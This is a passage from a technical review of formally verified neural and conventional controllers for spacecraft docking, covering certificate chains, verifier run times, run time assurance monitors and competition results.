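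For each method, they used Marabou to find the largest $\delta$ for which all the conditions hold. This direct check matters because a filtered certificate jumps to 1.2 at the edge of the unsafe region, so the Lipschitz argument does not apply there. They also simulated 10,000 flights per model, choosing the errors at each step to raise the certificate's value as much as possible.

| Training method | Largest proven error | Success with errors of 0.03 (%) | Success with errors of 0.05 (%) |
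|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0094 | 41 | 34 |
| Adversarial | 0.0131 | 51 | 17 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0156 | 100 | 86 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 0.0172 | 100 | 83 |

When they repeated the proofs with five runs per method, the averages were a little lower, ranging from 0.0086 to 0.0163, but the methods ranked in the same order. Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures under any method.

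An error of 0.0172 is 1.7 cm in position and 1.7 cm/s in velocity at every one-second step. Full thrust on one axis adds about 8.3 cm/s in that time, so a thruster that delivers 10 per cent too much force is well within the tolerance. A faulty sensor poses a different problem, because the controller would then choose its thrust for the wrong state. Wang and colleagues say they have not addressed observation errors.

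Their docking task is also easier than the original. The deputy starts within 1 m of the chief on each axis, and the speed limit is fixed at 0.5 m/s per axis instead of tightening as the deputy approaches. The fixed limit allows an overall speed of 0.71 m/s where the original rule allows about 0.2 m/s. The paper shows that certificates for a docking controller can remain valid despite realistic errors, but it does not show this for the tightening speed limit that makes docking safe.

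### Faster loops and other ways to check

The counterexample loop takes a lot of computation partly because training corrects individual points, while many verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output over a whole region. A network can be correct at every point and still have bounds so loose that the verifier must split the region into an enormous number of pieces to confirm this.

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the state space into boxes and calculate a bound on the worst violation possible in each one. Training reduces these bounds directly, and the program keeps splitting any box that it cannot yet verify. The final verifier starts from the same boxes, so it does not have to repeat the splitting.

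Their hardest test was a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane and has to estimate its state from limited measurements. Final verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 for the best earlier counterexample-guided method. The region from which the drone provably settles into a hover was 164 times as large. Because the region is eight-dimensional, this is equivalent to making it only about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension. Without the reused boxes, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Training often took longer than with the earlier method, although the total time for this drone was lower.

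Shi and colleagues prove that a system converges to a point, but not that it avoids an unsafe region, and they did not test their method on docking. But docking has only four state variables, fewer than their largest systems, and they expect the method to work for other safety properties. Their method looks like the most promising way to reduce the computation the docking loop needs.

Another option is to check the certificate during flight. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built a monitor that repeatedly calculates where a spacecraft could be over the next few seconds and verifies a barrier function only there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, with a new control decision every 100 milliseconds. An ordinary verifier did not finish checking one of the same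 networks in two hours. The monitor can trigger a backup controller when a check fails, but near the edge of the safe region the backup may not act in time. A barrier function also cannot show that the spacecraft will ever reach its target.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates as formulas, which automated solvers or the proof assistant Lean then check. When a check fails, the model receives the result and tries again. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. On the 49 that Fossil 2.0 could handle, it verified 38 and Fossil verified 8. The problems cover stability and safety but not reach-while-avoid tasks. If a system needs a controller, the language model writes that as a formula too. Proving properties of an already trained neural controller would still require a verifier that can handle the network.

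## Chaining certificates to cover a larger region

In the second half of the certificate paper, Mandal and colleagues divide the flight into stages to extend the proof from starts within 3 m of the chief on each axis to starts within 11 m. They first train and verify a controller that docks the deputy from a small starting region, along with a certificate that proves it does. Each later controller, with its own certificate, only has to bring the deputy from further out into the region covered by the pair trained before it.

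### How the stages fit together

Stage 0 does the docking. Every later stage $i$ has its own controller, its own certificate $V_i$ and the following goal:

$$\mathcal{X}_G^i = \{x \notin \mathcal{X}_U^{i-1} : V_{i-1}(x) \le \beta\} \cup \mathcal{X}_G$$

This is the docking square plus every state that is safe in stage $i-1$ and has $V_{i-1} \le \beta$. It includes states in which the deputy is moving, which is necessary because a deputy arriving from further out is still in motion, while the starting regions contain only deputies at rest. Stage $i-1$ can take over from these states because Marabou has checked that $V_{i-1}$ falls from every state with a value up to $\beta$, whether or not the deputy is moving, until the deputy reaches that stage's goal.

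The starting region must grow or stay the same from one stage to the next, and the last one must be the full region the team wants to cover. The unsafe set must shrink or stay the same. It must always contain every state that is unsafe in the real task. In early stages it may contain other states too, but in the last stage it must match the task exactly. In the docking chains, speeding is unsafe at every stage, and the position limit moves outward with the starting region.

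A larger goal makes each stage easier. If the previous stage covers [-9, 9], the controller for [-11, 11] only has to reach that region, rather than a square 0.7 m wide. Two thirds of its own starting region already counts as the goal, so its certificate has to decrease only on the way there. With too few training points from the remaining third, the network can give almost every state a value above $\beta$, where the decrease condition doesn't apply. The team therefore deliberately picks points in that band and adds some of their neighbours.

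Mandal and colleagues considered further enlarging the goal to include every region that any earlier certificate covers, which would leave each new controller less to do. Under the formula above, for example, controller 4 has to keep flying a deputy that is in a state $V_0$ covers but $V_3$ does not. But with the larger goal, each check would have to include all the earlier certificate networks, so the fifth stage would involve four of them instead of one. The team judged that this would take too much computation, especially for Marabou, and kept the simpler goal.

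### A flight from 10 m away

The team's longest chain has five stages, with starting regions [-3, 3], [-5, 5], [-7, 7], [-9, 9] and [-11, 11]. If the deputy starts at rest at (10, 0), a simple switching program finds the smallest starting region that contains it. That region is [-11, 11], so controller 4 runs first.

The program computes $V_3$ at each step. Controller 3 takes over when $V_3$ is at most 1 and the deputy is within stage 3's speed and position limits. It flies the deputy until $V_2$ is at most 1, then controller 2 flies it until $V_1$ is at most 1, and controller 1 flies it until $V_0$ is at most 1. Controller 0 then takes the deputy into the docking square. If the deputy already meets the next condition when a controller takes over, the program switches to the next controller immediately. Four of the five certificates are part of the flight software as well as the proof, because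 the program uses them to determine when to switch.

Safe arrival follows from applying the single-certificate theorem five times. Controller 4 starts from a state with $V_4 \le 1$, so it reaches its goal in a finite number of steps without entering an unsafe state. Controller 3 has the same guarantee from that goal state, and so on down the chain. The program only switches to a lower-numbered controller, so there are at most four switches. Every stage's unsafe set contains the real unsafe set, so the deputy obeys the speed limit throughout.

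The guaranteed time limit gets longer with each added stage, because the limits for the stages add up. If each certificate has a minimum of −10, the limit for five stages is 550 million steps, or about 17 years.

### What the chains cost

At [-4, 4], where a single certificate had failed in all five runs, the chain succeeded in every run, whether the team built it on [-2, 2], on [-3, 3] or on both. The only stage that failed in any chain was an initial one covering [-3, 3].

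The chain to [-11, 11] took 20,641 seconds at best, or about 5.7 hours. The average was 27,860 seconds and the worst case 32,834. All three totals assume the fastest of five runs at every earlier stage, so only the last stage varies between them. Subtracting the cumulative times that Mandal and colleagues report gives the cost of each stage:

| Starting region (m) | Runs verified | Fastest run (s) | Mean verified run (s) |
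|---|---|---|---|
| [-3, 3] | 2 of 5 | 3,650 | 6,645 |
| [-5, 5] | 5 of 5 | 2,876 | 7,066 |
| [-7, 7] | 5 of 5 | 2,632 | 3,645 |
| [-9, 9] | 5 of 5 | 3,761 | 6,855 |
| [-11, 11] | 5 of 5 | 7,722 | 14,941 |

The 5.7 hours is realistic for someone who runs five copies of each stage in parallel and continues with whichever finishes first. Running each stage once would take about 10.9 hours on average, not counting the failed runs at [-3, 3].

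The success of the later stages does not seem to have depended on choosing the fastest run. In a separate test, the team attempted ten two-stage chains to [-4, 4], two from each of their five certificates for [-2, 2], and completed all ten. The second stage took from 1.6 to 5.8 hours. The shortest and longest runs started from the same first certificate, so most of the variation comes from luck in the later training.

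Adding more stages can also waste time. The team reached [-7, 7] in 10,171 seconds on average with three stages 2 m apart, but needed 15,967 seconds with five stages 1 m apart. They chose the regions by hand and left a general method for choosing them to future work.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees safe docking from every position in the 22 m square if the deputy starts at rest. It also covers some moving starts, those to which a certificate gives a value of at most 1, but nobody has described that set in terms of speeds and positions. An operator could check whether a particular moving start is covered by computing its value.

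The model is two-dimensional, so the deputy never leaves the orbital plane and never has to turn to face the docking port. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are exact, an assumption Wang and colleagues later relaxed for a simpler version of the task.

Marabou checks the deputy's state at each time step but not in between. In principle, the deputy could briefly exceed the speed limit between steps, but this matters little in this task. With constant thrust during a one-second step, the velocity changes almost linearly, so the deputy is rarely faster mid-step than at the faster of the two ends. The speed limit changes by less than 0.0005 m/s over the distance the deputy can travel in that time. Checking only at time steps would matter more for a rule about collisions with small obstacles, which a fast vehicle might pass through between two checks.

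The size of the region is a more serious limitation. The 22 m square covers less than 1 per cent of the area within the benchmark's 150 m radius. At 2 m per stage, the team would need about 70 more certificates to reach that distance. The last stage also took the longest, although five runs are too few to show that the time per stage keeps rising.

### Run time assurance

Kerianne Hobbs, the Air Force researcher who co-authored the training paper, led the write-up of STARS, a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory programme on autonomous satellites. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) call the docking verification done with Stanford a state-of-the-art achievement. They add that it shows the limits of current methods, which work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics. Their point about these limits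 is more telling because Hobbs had a stake in the work.

STARS later took on harder tasks. In one, several spacecraft inspect a tumbling satellite. They must also rotate, and a point counts as inspected only if the Sun lights it. For safety, the programme used run time assurance, a separate monitor between the controller and the thrusters that passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones, so nobody has to verify the neural network. Spacecraft already have a crude version called "safe mode", which after a fault keeps the solar panels charging and tries to contact the ground.

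One type of monitor predicts where a command would lead and, if the result is unsafe, switches to a backup controller that engineers have already verified. Another type adjusts the command as little as possible. It uses a function $h$ that is zero or more when the spacecraft obeys a rule. For the docking speed limit, this could be the remaining margin, $h = 0.2 + 2nd - v$. If the controller asks for thrust $u_{\text{des}}$, the monitor solves

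$$\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The constraint limits how fast the margin can shrink. If $\alpha$ halves its input and the deputy is 0.05 m/s below the limit, the margin may shrink by at most 0.025 m/s each second. At the limit itself it may not shrink at all.

Hobbs and colleagues developed monitors that enforce 14 constraints at once, including limits on battery charge and temperature and a requirement to keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. In their prototype interface, an operator can change a limit or switch it off for a particular mission. Changing the speed limit in the docking proof would require verifying the chain of certificates again.

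Like a barrier function, a monitor cannot guarantee that the spacecraft will finish its task, because a deputy could hover 5 m from the chief forever without breaking the speed limit. Hobbs and colleagues found that controllers trained with a monitor can come to depend on it in risky states unless the reward penalises its interventions. The certificate chain proves that the spacecraft will both stay safe and arrive, but only for a system small enough to verify.

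### Later proofs for docking

Docking is also one of the problems in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification software. The competition uses a controller with the benchmark's original 256-neuron tanh layers. The deputy starts with both coordinates between 70 and 106 m and a speed of up to 0.28 m/s along each axis. The software has to prove only that the deputy obeys the speed limit for 40 one-second steps, during which it remains far from the chief. No entrant in 2025 proved this for the full starting region.

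The starting region leaves very little margin below the speed limit. At (70, 70), a deputy moving at 0.28 m/s on both axes has a speed of 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. A second of full thrust on one axis changes its velocity by 0.083 m/s, so a verifier that estimates the thrust even slightly loosely may be unable to rule out a violation.

In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tried the same problem with a new verifier, CLIPPER. Barrett also co-authored both docking papers. CLIPPER calculates bounds on the controller and the equations of motion together. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits a range of states or the input range of a neuron and tries again on each part. It solved 10 of the competition's 12 problem instances, more than any of the five tools the researchers compared it with, but its result on docking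 was inconclusive, as were those of the three other tools that could handle tanh neurons. The docking controller, which is the network the team set aside in 2024 in favour of a smaller one, may be safe, but these tools still cannot verify it, even for a 40-second flight.

Two months later, Fabian Kresse of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and five colleagues proved much more about a different kind of controller. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, they trained controllers made of logic circuits. The circuit first sorts each input into one of a fixed set of ranges, which divides the state space into cells, and every state in a cell gets the same thrust. A verifier can then move a whole box of states through the equations of motion without estimating what a neural network does across the box. That removes one of the main sources of error in reachability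 analysis, the approach that had failed for Mandal and colleagues.

If a box might reach an unsafe state, the program searches for a different thrust that avoids that state. If no thrust works, the mistake came earlier, so the program goes back a step and searches there. It then changes the controller only in the affected cells and repeats the verification.

Kresse and colleagues started the deputy with both coordinates between 70 and 120 m and up to 0.28 m/s on each axis, which contains the competition's region. They used the docking square from the certificate paper and required the deputy to reach it safely, checking the speed limit between time steps as well as at them. They certified all three controllers they trained:

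- One had no violations in simulation, but the program still had to change five cells before it could complete the proof. This took 0.25 hours.
- Another needed no changes and took 0.38 hours.
- The last broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated flights from the starting region. The program changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total, and took 1.09 hours.

The calculation ran for more than 850 steps before every box had reached the docking square. This gives a time limit on the order of a quarter of an hour, which is far more useful than the chain's 17 years. The region has about five times the area of the 22 m square and includes starts with nonzero velocity. But it lies to one side of the chief and contains no starts close to it, including (10, 0), so it does not replace the earlier result. The running times are hard to compare because Kresse and colleagues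 used a powerful graphics processor and the 2024 team used ordinary ones. The method requires controllers that are constant within each cell, so it cannot certify the 2024 ReLU networks in their current form.

### Why not use a conventional controller?

The equations of motion in this task are linear, and engineers have long known how to design controllers for linear systems and prove that they work. Kresse and colleagues used one themselves, a simple rule that aims at the chief at 0.15 m/s, to generate candidates when their program searched for a safer thrust.

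Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, show how far the conventional approach can go. They study docking under a speed limit with a controller that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u = Kx$, and a certificate of the form $V(x) = x^\top P x$. If the next state is $x' = Ax + Bu$, then

$$V(x) - V(x') = x^\top \left(P - (A+BK)^\top P\,(A+BK)\right) x$$

This is positive for every nonzero state if and only if the matrix in the middle is positive definite. A computer can check that in milliseconds with exact arithmetic, without splitting any ReLU cases. For the planar docking task, $K$ would contain eight numbers and $P$ ten, while the five-stage chain has about 8,400 trained weights.

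The speed limit needs a separate check, and the formula no longer holds when the controller commands more thrust than the engines can give. Jain and colleagues deal with both. They prove that, with a thrust limit, the certificate still decreases for a hand-designed controller and for the best design from all but one of their search methods. Some of those methods use language models to propose the numbers, but on docking a conventional optimiser did about as well as the strongest models. The proof assistant Lean checks their proofs, so the proofs do not depend on a large verifier being bug-free.

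One of their experiments supports the 2024 team's decision to train the controller and certificate together. Every run produced new certified designs when the search kept certified designs as it went, but none did when the search ignored certification. A later attempt to find certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the search that ignored certification succeeded for only two.

A neural network is hard to justify for this docking task on safety grounds alone. Mandal and colleagues chose the task as a test case because other researchers had already proposed it as a challenge and it has natural safety and liveness properties. They expect learned controllers to be worthwhile in more complex environments, and learned certificates to scale better than hand-designed ones. Hobbs and colleagues add that small networks trained on the ground need very little computing power in orbit, whereas controllers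 that solve an optimisation problem at every step can strain a spacecraft's processor. But a fixed-matrix controller needs even less computing power. Mandal and colleagues did not test whether their network docks faster or uses less fuel than a conventional controller.
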